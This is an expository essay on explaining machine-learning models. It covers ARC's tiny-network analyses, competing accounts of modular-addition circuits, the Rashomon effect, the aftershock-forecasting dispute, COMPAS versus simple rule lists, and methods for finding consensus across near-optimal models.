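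How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to change the network's output can use any explanation that correctly predicts the effect of her change. But "the network first checks whether either answer is yes" is a claim about what happened inside the network, and another explanation that also has a perfect score may contradict it.

### A network with ten parameters

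The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mechanistic explanations of neural networks, judges an explanation by a different standard, namely whether it accounts for how well the network performs. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The family of networks that ARC has studied longest reads a list of numbers one at a time and outputs the position of the second-largest.

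The smallest network that ARC analyses in detail reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. It has two neurons and ten parameters, and it makes about one mistake in 13,000 lists. ARC also built a version by hand that is always right. After reading both numbers, the neurons in that version contain

u = max(x₁ − x₀, 0) and v = max(x₀ − x₁, 0).

The network picks the first position if u is larger and the second if v is larger. For the list 3, 5, u is 2 and v is 0, so it correctly picks the first position.

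Training found nearly the same solution. Its neurons contain

u = max(x₁ − px₀, 0) and v = max(rx₀ − x₁, 0) if x₀ is positive,

u = max(x₁ − qx₀, 0) and v = max(sx₀ − x₁, 0) if x₀ is negative,

where p and s are between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1. The network picks the second position when βv − αu is positive, where α and β are positive numbers that depend on the output weights. There are six regions to check.

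| x₀ | x₁ | Active neurons | βv − αu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below px₀ | v | β(rx₀ − x₁), always positive |
| Positive | Between px₀ and rx₀ | Both | (αp + βr)x₀ − (α + β)x₁ |
| Positive | Above rx₀ | u | −α(x₁ − px₀), always negative |
| Negative | Below qx₀ | v | β(sx₀ − x₁), always positive |
| Negative | Between qx₀ and sx₀ | Both | (αq + βs)x₀ − (α + β)x₁ |
| Negative | Above sx₀ | u | −α(x₁ − qx₀), always negative |

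In the four regions with one active neuron, the network is always right. For example, if x₀ is positive and x₁ is below px₀, then x₁ is the smaller number and the network picks it. The other two regions contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes. In these two regions, the network is always right only if the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ are equal in size. In the trained network, they match to within about one part in 2,048.

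Because of this small mismatch, the network makes mistakes in two thin wedges beside the line. Their combined angle is about 1/2,048 of a radian, out of 2π radians in a full circle. ARC draws the numbers from a standard normal distribution, which makes every direction in the plane equally likely, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. ARC got this figure, which agrees with the measured rate, from a handful of calculations. Estimating it by running the network on random lists would have taken tens of thousands of lists.

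### Counting surprise

ARC uses a method it calls surprise accounting to decide whether an explanation is complete. A check whose result had a 1 in 2 chance adds one bit of surprise, and one whose result had a 1 in 2,048 chance adds 11 bits. The total includes the surprise in the explanation's steps and any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy once the explanation is known.

| Step | Bits |
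|---|---|
| Signs of the ten parameters, and whether p, q, r and s are above or below 1 | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four one-neuron regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions | 22 |
| Remaining surprise about the accuracy | About 0 |
| Total | About 40 |

(The second row is unnecessary, because those comparisons depend only on whether p, q, r and s are above or below 1. The total could be 36.)

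ARC claims full understanding when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. Choosing the best of about a trillion random networks would be 40 bits of optimisation. Someone who selects that strictly should expect a network with one-in-a-trillion properties. If an explanation depends on more coincidences than the selection can account for, it has missed some reason why they occur together.

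Nobody has measured how many bits of optimisation went into the ten-parameter network. ARC argues that 40 is plausible, because training probably had to make the coefficients almost equal. Storing the weights at 32 bits each would take 320 bits, which sets an upper limit but one too high to settle the question. ARC's claim to understand this network fully is therefore partly a judgement, though the table of six regions explains almost everything about it.

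### Where the analysis stops

The next network has four neurons and 32 parameters, reads lists of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Each neuron can be active or inactive at each step, so there are at most 2¹² = 4,096 patterns, compared with 2⁴ = 16 in the ten-parameter network. ARC did not consider checking every region an adequate explanation here. It used approximate symmetries in the network to reduce the number of calculations and the surprise. The resulting estimates of accuracy were about as efficient as testing the network on random lists, and the analysis helped ARC build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time. ARC says that it "more-or-less" understands this network, but is less certain that it passes the surprise test.

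The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, takes lists of ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. It has up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns, far too many to check, so ARC looked for neurons with recognisable functions. Neurons 2 and 4 together track the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2's activation is the sum of the two neurons' previous activations, and neuron 4's is the amount, if any, by which the new number exceeds that sum. For a list that begins 3, 1, 5, their activations are approximately as follows.

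| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum (largest so far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Neuron 7 computes how far the latest number falls below the largest so far. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the second-latest number, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-latest. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network that calculates the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn, and it is right 99% of the time.

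ARC explained five of the trained network's 16 neurons but could not get much further. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its hand-built network. Its descriptions were also approximate, and the errors grow as the analysis reaches more complicated neurons. Without a way to handle those errors, ARC could not use what it had learned to predict the 95.3% figure.

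### Attempts to meet ARC's challenge

*AlgZoo* ends with a challenge to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as random testing does with the same amount of computation. This is easier than fully understanding the network, but random testing is hard to beat. Running the network on one list takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a laptop can test 10,000 lists almost instantly and estimate the accuracy with a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. So that a lucky guess doesn't count as success, ARC suggests averaging the squared error over many copies of the network with random noise added to their weights.

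Two people described their attempts in the forum comments on *AlgZoo*. One found a formula that accounts for 99% of the variation in the signals reaching four of the neurons. The formula uses the largest and second-largest numbers seen so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The commenter had only a partial idea of how the weights produce this pattern and had not looked at large parts of the network.

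The other, Martin Keane, noticed that the network is always right when all but the two largest numbers are set to zero. He then worked out which neurons are active at each step for each arrangement of those two numbers. Once the active neurons are known, the network's remaining steps combine into a single linear operation, which is much easier to analyse. But there are 90 arrangements, each with its own operation. Setting the other eight numbers to zero also removes the mistakes that anyone estimating the network's accuracy has to predict.

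Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, asked whether Keane could turn his argument into an estimate by deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. About six months after the post appeared, Hilton called the progress in the comments "fairly marginal" and said he knew of no other work specifically on these networks. The challenge was still open then, and neither the comments nor Hilton's reply mentions an AI system that had solved it.

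In 2026, ARC ran a related contest with prizes for estimating the average output of networks with random weights, and encouraged contestants to use language models. According to Hilton, many entries in the warm-up round appeared to be partly the work of language models. The best entries seemed to build on a method from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which tracks how the weights transform the distribution of inputs. This method beats random testing for random networks with many neurons per layer, but it breaks down as the number of layers grows. ARC still describes the equivalent problem for trained networks as hard "even for tiny models".

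### Two algorithms for clock arithmetic

Researchers have also asked whether different networks learn the same algorithm for the same task. They have often studied modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a clock with 59 numbers, which gives 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. They compared a network that used attention, a mechanism that lets a network adjust how it combines its inputs, with a similar network whose attention settings were fixed.

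Both networks represent the numbers as points on circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with adjustable attention used an algorithm that earlier researchers had found, which they call the Clock. It adds the two angles, using identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b,

and so has to multiply numbers derived from the two inputs. The network with fixed attention used what they call the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two points. On a 12-hour clock with a radius of 1, the midpoints of 7 and 6, 8 and 5, and 10 and 3 all lie on one line through the centre, and all three pairs add up to 1. The network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on, much like finding a slice of pizza.

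The Pizza algorithm has difficulty with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is at the centre whatever their sum. For example, 10 and 4 add up to 2, and 11 and 5 add up to 4, but both pairs have the same midpoint. The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos((a − b)/2)|, which shrinks as the numbers get farther apart. The three pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints 0.97, 0.71 and 0.26 from the centre. The network reduces the problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, but with three it was 91.4%.

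The gap between the two inputs should affect a Pizza network's score for the correct answer but not a Clock network's, which gives researchers a way to tell the algorithms apart. On a scale from 0, where the score depends only on the gap, to 1, where the gap makes no difference, the network with fixed attention was at 0.17 and the other network was at 0.85. When the fixed-attention network was reduced to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its output scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks seemed to use neither.

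McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed that these are two algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they describe both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine any whole number from 0 to 14. Because 59 is prime, it has no useful divisors, but groups of neurons can respond at roughly regular intervals. One group in the Pizza network, for example, responds to numbers about 59/15 ≈ 3.9 apart. Each group narrows down the answer, and several together determine it.

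Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and say that the Clock algorithm does not occur naturally in practice. They re-examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both kinds, the total that reaches a neuron just after the attention step is approximately

cos(a + φ) + cos(b + φ) = cos φ (cos a + cos b) − sin φ (sin a + sin b),

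where a and b are the angles of the two inputs and φ is a constant that differs between neurons. Each neuron therefore receives only a mixture of cos a + cos b and sin a + sin b, which are the coordinates of the midpoint multiplied by two. In the supposed Clock network, as in the Pizza network, two such quantities accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group of neurons. A third design, which keeps the two inputs separate at the start, needed four quantities. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat its geometry as a more general form of the same structure.

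This is strong evidence that the two networks start the calculation in the same way. But networks that start from the same two sums can still produce scores that depend on the gap to different degrees, so the difference between 0.17 and 0.85 remains. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge "low level differences" between the networks. Whether those differences make them separate algorithms depends partly on how much detail a description of an algorithm should include.

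### From tiny networks to large ones

Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks are tiny, but they are enough to disprove the general claim that a perfect circuit or a perfect match with an algorithm must be unique. The number of explanations found in them is much weaker evidence about large networks, because it rose with the number of neurons but fell when the network had more tasks. The researchers argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

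Small networks are also not always easier to explain. In January 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread about networks that recognise handwritten digits. Without a hidden layer, such a network is fairly simple to analyse, because each pixel counts for or against each digit. Adding one hidden layer produced neurons they could not interpret. They eventually turned to language models and had more success explaining parts of those.

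ARC nevertheless considers understanding its tiny networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model, because language models can easily do the same tasks. That argument applies only to full understanding, since someone who wants to know how a language model does one particular thing may not need to know how it finds the second-largest number in a list. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that every network's behaviour very probably has a good explanation, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising pattern they have found in simpler systems. He thinks there is a less than even chance that finding such explanations for neural networks is practical.

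The number of inputs had little to do with how far these analyses got. The XOR networks had only two yes-or-no inputs, yet the number of explanations for them grew with the size of the hidden layers. If a bank had a network like this that nobody could explain, it could replace the network with a table of its four outputs. The table would produce the same decisions, and an engineer could fully explain how it produces them. This would not work for ARC's networks, whose inputs can be any numbers.

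## Rival models fitted to the same few measurements

Even if researchers agreed on how one network computes its answers, they would still have to say why anyone should use it instead of a different model that predicts equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman illustrated this problem in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) with an analyst who wants to predict an outcome from five of thirty measured variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and several quite different choices can come within 1% of the lowest error, each implying that different variables matter. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories about the same death.

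Later researchers turned the idea into a definition. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose error is within a small margin ε of the best:

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

F is the class of models the analyst is willing to consider, L(f) is a model's error, and f* is the model in F with the lowest error. The analyst chooses both F and ε, so the same data can give many Rashomon sets.

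To see what such a set looks like, suppose we have records of 100 people released from prison, with two yes-or-no features.

| Under 25 | More than three prior arrests | People | Rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40 | 10 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 6 |
| No | Yes | 10 | 6 |
| Yes | Yes | 40 | 30 |

The best rule predicts rearrest for anyone with at least one of the two features, and it is correct for 72 people. A rule that uses only age and a rule that uses only prior arrests are each correct for 70. None of the other 13 possible rules is correct for more than 68, so with ε = 0.02 the Rashomon set contains three rules.

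All three models predict rearrest for a 22-year-old with five prior arrests. SHAP attributes the prediction entirely to his age under the first single-feature rule, entirely to his record under the second, and equally to both under the best rule. Each explanation is faithful to its own model. A difference of two people in a hundred could easily be due to chance, so the records are weak grounds for preferring one model over the others.

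### Forecasting aftershocks

A published dispute about earthquakes followed much the same pattern. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to forecast where aftershocks would occur. They divided the ground around each large earthquake, or mainshock, into cubes 5 km on a side, and the network predicted whether each cube would have an aftershock within a year. It used the change in stress that the mainshock caused at the centre of the cube. A stress change has six independent components, and the network received their absolute values and the negatives of those values, so its twelve inputs contained only six independent values.

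DeVries and colleagues used data from 118 mainshocks and set aside about a quarter of them for testing. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random cube with aftershocks higher than a random cube without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The network scored 0.849, compared with 0.583 for Coulomb failure stress, the usual physical criterion, which estimates whether a mainshock has pushed nearby faults closer to slipping.

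DeVries and colleagues then looked for physical meaning in what the network had learned. They ran it on an idealised fault 60 km long and compared its forecast with 40 simpler quantities. Three each accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the forecast. One was the von Mises yield criterion, another was the largest change in shear stress, and the third added up the sizes of the six stress components. All three measure how much the stress changed, whatever the direction. DeVries and colleagues concluded that the network had identified "physical quantities that may control earthquake triggering".

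The reply came from Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*. They replaced the network with a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. Its only input was one of those three stress measures. They then tried a second logistic regression that did not use stress at all, only the distance r from the cube to the part of the fault that slipped and the average slip d, both in metres:

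Pr = 1/(1 + exp(−[10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d]))

| Model | Inputs | Fitted parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulomb failure stress | One stress measure | None | 0.58 |
| Neural network | Twelve stress values | 13,451 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | One stress measure | 2 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | Distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 |

Even the two parameters in the third row were unnecessary for that score. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks the cubes, and a logistic regression with one input ranks them in the same order as the input, or in reverse.

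The distance model is easy to work through by hand. The coefficient on distance is twice the size of the coefficient on slip, so the score depends only on slip divided by the square of distance (d/r²). For a slip of 1 m, the score is 0.71 for a cube 10 km away, 0.50 at 24 km and 0.33 at 50 km. The training data contained equal numbers of cubes with and without aftershocks, so these scores are not real probabilities. Only 5.4% of test cubes that scored above 0.5 had an aftershock, and Mignan and Broccardo found the same percentage for the network when they reproduced it.

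*Nature*, which had published the network, also published the criticism, as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*. Brendan Meade, one of the network's designers, replied that the existence of a close, simpler approximation was "a core result of our paper", according to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019). He had a point, since the original paper includes a figure in which two of the simple stress measures score about 0.847. But as Mignan and Broccardo noted, the same group had already published scores of about 0.85 for these measures in 2017, the year before the network paper, so the network had added almost nothing to the accuracy of the forecasts.

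Data scientist Rajiv Shah had separately alleged that information from the paper's test data leaked into training. Meade and DeVries told *Nature* that they were earthquake scientists and that they wanted to understand where aftershocks occur. If that was their goal, the physical explanation matters more than the model's score.

### What became of the physical explanation

The network gives a high score to a cube near the fault. Two possible explanations for why aftershocks are likely there are that the stress changed a lot and that the cube is close to a fault that slipped a long way. DeVries and colleagues' comparison is good evidence that the network follows the stress change, since distance, one of their 40 quantities, matched the forecast less well than the three stress measures did. But earthquakes need not follow the same rule as the network.

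The two explanations are also hard to separate because DeVries and colleagues calculated the stress from estimates of how the fault had slipped, rather than measuring it. Mignan and Broccardo point out that such calculations assume, for instance, that the rock is uniform. Cubes near a large slip will usually have large calculated stress changes. Khawaja, Maleki Asayesh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards improving the spatial testability of aftershock forecast models*, use a forecast that falls with the square of distance, which they say mirrors how the stress change weakens. On that reading, d/r² is a rough estimate of stress.

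Sharma, Hainzl and colleagues (2020) changed the ranking in *Is Coulomb Stress the Best Choice for Aftershock Forecasting?* They used 289 reconstructions of fault slip, compared with 199 in the original study, and also tested how well each model predicted the number of aftershocks. The simple stress measures performed better than both Coulomb stress and the distance-and-slip model. This favours the stress explanation but doesn't show that these stress quantities cause aftershocks.

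The low score for Coulomb stress is weaker evidence than it looks. Coulomb theory predicts more earthquakes in some places and fewer in others called stress shadows. Parsons (2020), in *On the use of receiver operating character tests*, invented a set of earthquakes that all fell where the theory predicts an increase. By the AUC test, the Coulomb forecast still barely beat one that contained no information and predicted an increase everywhere. Adding as few as four earthquakes in the shadows removed its advantage.

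Khawaja and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 500 simulated aftershocks and found that the test could no longer separate the two forecasts cleanly once three of them fell in the shadows. They estimate that the test needs earthquakes in at least 8% of the cells to tell a nearly perfect forecast from an uninformative one. They recommend a different score and a grid with smaller cells near the fault. Even with these improvements, a forecast based only on distance beat Coulomb stress in its usual form for the aftershocks of the 1992 Landers earthquake in California and the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan.

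Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, suggests how the theory could still be right, though he calls the idea speculation. If a mainshock releases all the stress that had built up in the region, the calculated Coulomb stress rises on every side of the fault, and the theory predicts the same pattern as distance does. The two explanations that had seemed to be rivals would then both be right.

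Mignan blames the whole episode on using a deep network for a table with only twelve features, although such networks best suit images and other raw data. *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019), a review of 77 papers, similarly concludes that simpler models seem to do at least as well when researchers use so few features. The simpler model is certainly easier to read, but its simplicity does not settle whether stress or distance is the better explanation, because either can be written as a one-line formula.

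### COMPAS and its simple rivals

COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It gives each person a score from 1 to 10, and its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the exact formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the scores and records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and accused the program of racial bias. Researchers have since used these records to compare COMPAS with other models.

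In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) used data on 7,214 of these defendants, arrested in 2013 and 2014. For 65.4% of them, COMPAS correctly predicted whether they would be charged with a new crime within two years. A logistic regression with seven features was right for 66.6%, and one with only age and the number of previous convictions was right for 66.8%. Dressel and Farid also recruited 400 people online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 defendants. They were right 62% of the time on average.

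Elaine Angelino, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues went further and produced a model that fits in one sentence. Their program, CORELS, which they described in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2018), searches for a short list of if-then rules and proves that no other list of the same kind achieves a better balance of accuracy and length on the training data. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, give one of its results. It predicts an arrest if the defendant

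- is a man aged 19 or 20,
- is aged 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

The rule predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rules of this kind are about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward data. Rudin and colleagues don't recommend that courts use this one, but they point out that anybody can read it and object to it.

Dressel and Farid described COMPAS as a model with 137 features, which made the comparison with two features especially striking. The developer, equivant, rejected that figure in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, explaining that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the 137 items help officials decide what support a person needs. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who had no ties to the company, agreed in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that few of the changeable factors COMPAS records, such as employment,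 affect its risk score.

Both counts can be defended, because COMPAS combines many answers into a few inputs. Its published formula for the risk of violent crime has five terms, two for age and three for subscales, which are totals of answers to several questions. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questions behind those three subscales. As with a FICO score, a defendant cannot tell from the totals alone which of her answers raised them.

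equivant also drew the opposite lesson from the equal accuracy. If a different method does as well as COMPAS, it argued, this confirms that COMPAS works. That is a fair reading of the accuracy figures, but it gives no reason to prefer a secret model to one that a judge can read.

### Reconstructing COMPAS without all its inputs

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to work out part of the secret formula from the published scores, but they lacked many of the inputs.

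| Subscale | Questions available | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General score |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violence score |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violence score |
| Vocational and educational | 0 of 12 | Both |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General score |

For the general score, 22 of the 26 answers were missing. Other researchers had fitted a model to just the features they had, so their estimates of the effect of age could include part of the effect of the missing answers, as with smoking in the earlier medical example.

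Rudin and colleagues worked around this problem by assuming that COMPAS adds up separate contributions and that every contribution except those from age is at least zero. Someone arrested for the first time, with the lowest possible value on every subscale, then has the lowest possible score for their age. If the data include such a person for most ages, the lowest scores at those ages reflect only the effect of age, whatever the missing answers were.

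COMPAS's guide for practitioners gives a formula in which age has a constant weight, so the lowest scores, plotted against age, should have formed a straight line, but they formed a curve. Rudin and colleagues estimated that each year of age lowers the underlying general score by 0.056 up to about age 33, by 0.032 from then until about 50, and by 0.021 after that. They fitted this curve to 100 people and acknowledged that only COMPAS's designers could confirm it.

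ProPublica had reported that Black defendants received higher scores even after it allowed for age, sex and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica's analysis treated the effect of age as a straight line, and that once they subtract the curved effect of age, the scores do not necessarily depend on race. Their explanation is an alternative to ProPublica's, but it does not prove that race, or something closely related to it, plays no part, because the missing answers could include such a factor.

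Northpointe replied that the formula in the guide was "clearly informal" and that the guide was not the place to discuss how the program transforms its variables. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that their curve might be right, and noted that the description Northpointe called informal was an equation. Northpointe also said that agencies using COMPAS already have full access to its variables and logic, but this does not help an outside researcher or a defendant who wants to check her own score.

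Some defendants in the data had long criminal records but low scores. Rudin and colleagues could not tell whether someone had entered the wrong data, the program had miscalculated, or answers they could not see had lowered the scores.

### What the short rule explains

The CORELS rule predicts that a 20-year-old man with no prior offences will be arrested. The complete reason is that he is a man aged 19 or 20. No other fact about him could change the prediction, and he can check it himself. A judge who knows the rule also knows what it ignores, such as a place on a drug treatment programme, and can consider that separately.

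One model gives a woman of the same age with the same record the opposite prediction. Dressel and Farid's two-feature model does not use sex, so it gives the man and the woman the same prediction. The counterfactual explanation "You would have received a different prediction if you were a woman" is therefore true for the first model and false for the second, though the two are about equally accurate.

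The rule does not explain why COMPAS gave this man his score. Matching the accuracy of COMPAS is much easier than matching its predictions. When the outcome is yes or no, two models disagree about a person exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. COMPAS was wrong about 34.6% of defendants and the two-feature model about 33.2%. Given those figures, the models could disagree about anywhere from 1.4% of defendants, if their mistakes overlap as much as possible, to 67.8%, if they never make a mistake about the same person. Even if they agreed on everyone, COMPAS could be basing its scores on answers about work or drugs that correlate with age and criminal record.

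The rule also doesn't explain what the man will do. It is wrong about roughly one person in three, partly because individual lives are unpredictable. People with more than three prior offences may be more likely to be arrested later because of their habits, their circumstances or how closely the police watch them, and any of these causes would produce the same rule.

### Listing every good model

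An analyst can look for what all the good models have in common instead of choosing one to defend. One way to find these models is by sampling. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* generated 350 nearly optimal logistic regressions from the Broward data, using six yes-or-no features, to see how much the importance of race varied among them.

A sample can miss models that would change the conclusion, so a complete list is better. Two yes-or-no features allow only 16 rules, few enough to check by hand, but six allow 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. Researchers therefore restrict the class to small decision trees. Rui Xin, Chudi Zhong and colleagues showed how to list all the good ones in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022). Their program, TreeFARMS, gives each tree a penalty equal to its error rate plus a fixed amount for every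 leaf, an endpoint where the tree makes a prediction. For each partial tree, the program calculates the lowest penalty that any completion could have, and discards all the completions if that penalty is too high.

In the example of 100 released prisoners, suppose the penalty per leaf and the margin are both 0.01. The following trees qualify, excluding those with a split that leads to the same prediction on both sides.

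| Tree | Error | Leaves | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.30 | 2 | 0.32 |
| Prior arrests only | 0.30 | 2 | 0.32 |
| Age first, then prior arrests | 0.28 | 3 | 0.31 |
| Prior arrests first, then age | 0.28 | 3 | 0.31 |

The last two trees make the same prediction for everyone and differ only in the order of their questions. Counting them separately would repeat, on a small scale, the double-counting that inflated the number of explanations for the XOR networks. Hayden McTavish, Zachery Boner and colleagues addressed this problem in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) by rewriting each tree as a logical formula that does not depend on the order of the questions. Trees with the same predictions then have the same formula, so an analyst can count them once. The formula also shows when a missing answer makes no difference. Someone with more than three prior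 arrests gets the same prediction at any age, so her age does not have to be recorded, although the tree that starts with age appears to need it.

The other difficulty is computing time, because the number of possible trees grows very quickly with their depth. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025), by Varun Babbar, Hayden McTavish and colleagues, reduces the work by searching carefully near the top of a tree and taking the question that looks best near the bottom. This is faster by orders of magnitude and produces trees almost as good as the best possible. Babbar and colleagues use the same shortcut to find sets of good trees, but such a set may be incomplete, so a statement that holds for every tree in it might fail for one that the search missed.

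### Rankings on which all good models agree

An analyst who has the set can choose to report only what is true of every model in it. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2023), by Gabriel Laberge, Yann Pequignot and colleagues, develops this idea for attributions. Their method ranks one feature above another only if all the good models do, and otherwise leaves the pair unranked. Suppose three good models give the features these shares of the same prediction.

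| | Prior arrests | Age | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Model 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Model 3 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The analyst can report that prior arrests and age rank above sex, because they do in every model. She can't rank prior arrests against age, because the second model reverses their order. Averaging the three columns would put prior arrests slightly ahead (0.223 against 0.22) and hide the fact that the models order them differently. Laberge and colleagues applied the method to additive models, random forests and kernel ridge regression, for which they could work with the Rashomon set mathematically.

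A wider margin ε admits more models, which can remove rankings from the consensus but cannot add any. In the example of released prisoners, a margin of 0.01 in the error rate admits only the best rule, which treats age and prior arrests equally. A margin of 0.02 also admits the two single-feature rules, one using only age and the other only prior arrests, so they rank the features in opposite orders. The data do not determine the right margin, so a report of consensus should state the margin and the class of models.

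The list also depends on which people happen to be in the data. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), by Jon Donnelly, Srikar Katta and colleagues, deals with this by resampling the data many times, finding the good models for each sample, and reporting how a feature's importance varies across all these models.

Models can agree on how important an input is and still be wrong about how it relates to the target in the world. In the earlier suppressor example, every accurate model has to use x₂, so all of them would assign it importance even though it is unrelated to the target. Models with the same inputs also lack the same information. If nobody recorded drug use, every good model may give age too much weight.

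Jon Donnelly, Srikar Katta and colleagues addressed this last problem in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025). Their method uses the Rashomon set to calculate an upper and a lower bound on how important a feature would be if the data included the missing variables. They tested it on partly simulated data and on a credit-risk task. A range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number here, but calculating it from the records requires assuming a limit on how much the missing variables could matter.

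### Equal accuracy in one place

All these comparisons depend on the data researchers used. Suppose a second county has the same rearrest rate for each of the four kinds of people in the earlier example, but different proportions of each kind.

| Under 25 | More than three prior arrests | People | Rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 12 | 3 |
| Yes | No | 60 | 36 |
| No | Yes | 20 | 12 |
| Yes | Yes | 8 | 6 |

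The rule based on age is now correct for 59 people and the rule based on prior arrests for 51, although both were correct for 70 in the first county. The rule that uses both features is correct for 63. The single-feature rules had looked interchangeable because they can disagree only about people with exactly one of the two features, who made up just 20 of the first 100.

Dressel and Farid trained their two-feature rival to COMPAS on 80% of the defendants and tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this with many random divisions. equivant, the company that makes COMPAS, was therefore mistaken when it objected that they had probably tested the model on the same data they used to build it. But the company was right that the model had not passed an external test, because all the defendants came from one county.

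*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment under similar conditions and got nearly the same result, with untrained people and algorithms about equally accurate. The algorithms did better on three other datasets, which shows how much a tie can depend on the dataset. The study did not test whether two features are enough everywhere.

The Broward data also have faults. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff correctly to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. The files therefore contain too many reoffenders, which inflates the rearrest rate. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, criticise researchers for using such data as a standard test of algorithms without considering how the criminal justice system produced them. An arrest record, for example,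 shows whom the police arrested, not who committed a crime. Two models can predict arrests equally well but differ in how well they predict crimes, and comparing them on these records would not reveal the difference.

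## Field studies of what the inputs missed

To learn what a set of records leaves out, researchers have to look elsewhere, for example at how hospitals treated their patients or at what happened to a family between two surveys. Comparing models fitted to the same records can't reveal these omissions.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large medical project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. A less accurate program produced readable rules, one of which gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients, although their risk is much higher without hospital care. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but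 they had no good way to find other patterns like it in the networks, so they decided to use only models they could read.

In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. Their model adds up separate terms:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

Here p is the predicted probability of death. Each f_j depends on one feature and can be plotted as a graph, while each f_jk depends on a pair of features and can be plotted as a heat map. The model's whole rule consists of 46 graphs and ten heat maps. The model was also slightly more accurate than the harder-to-read models it was compared with.

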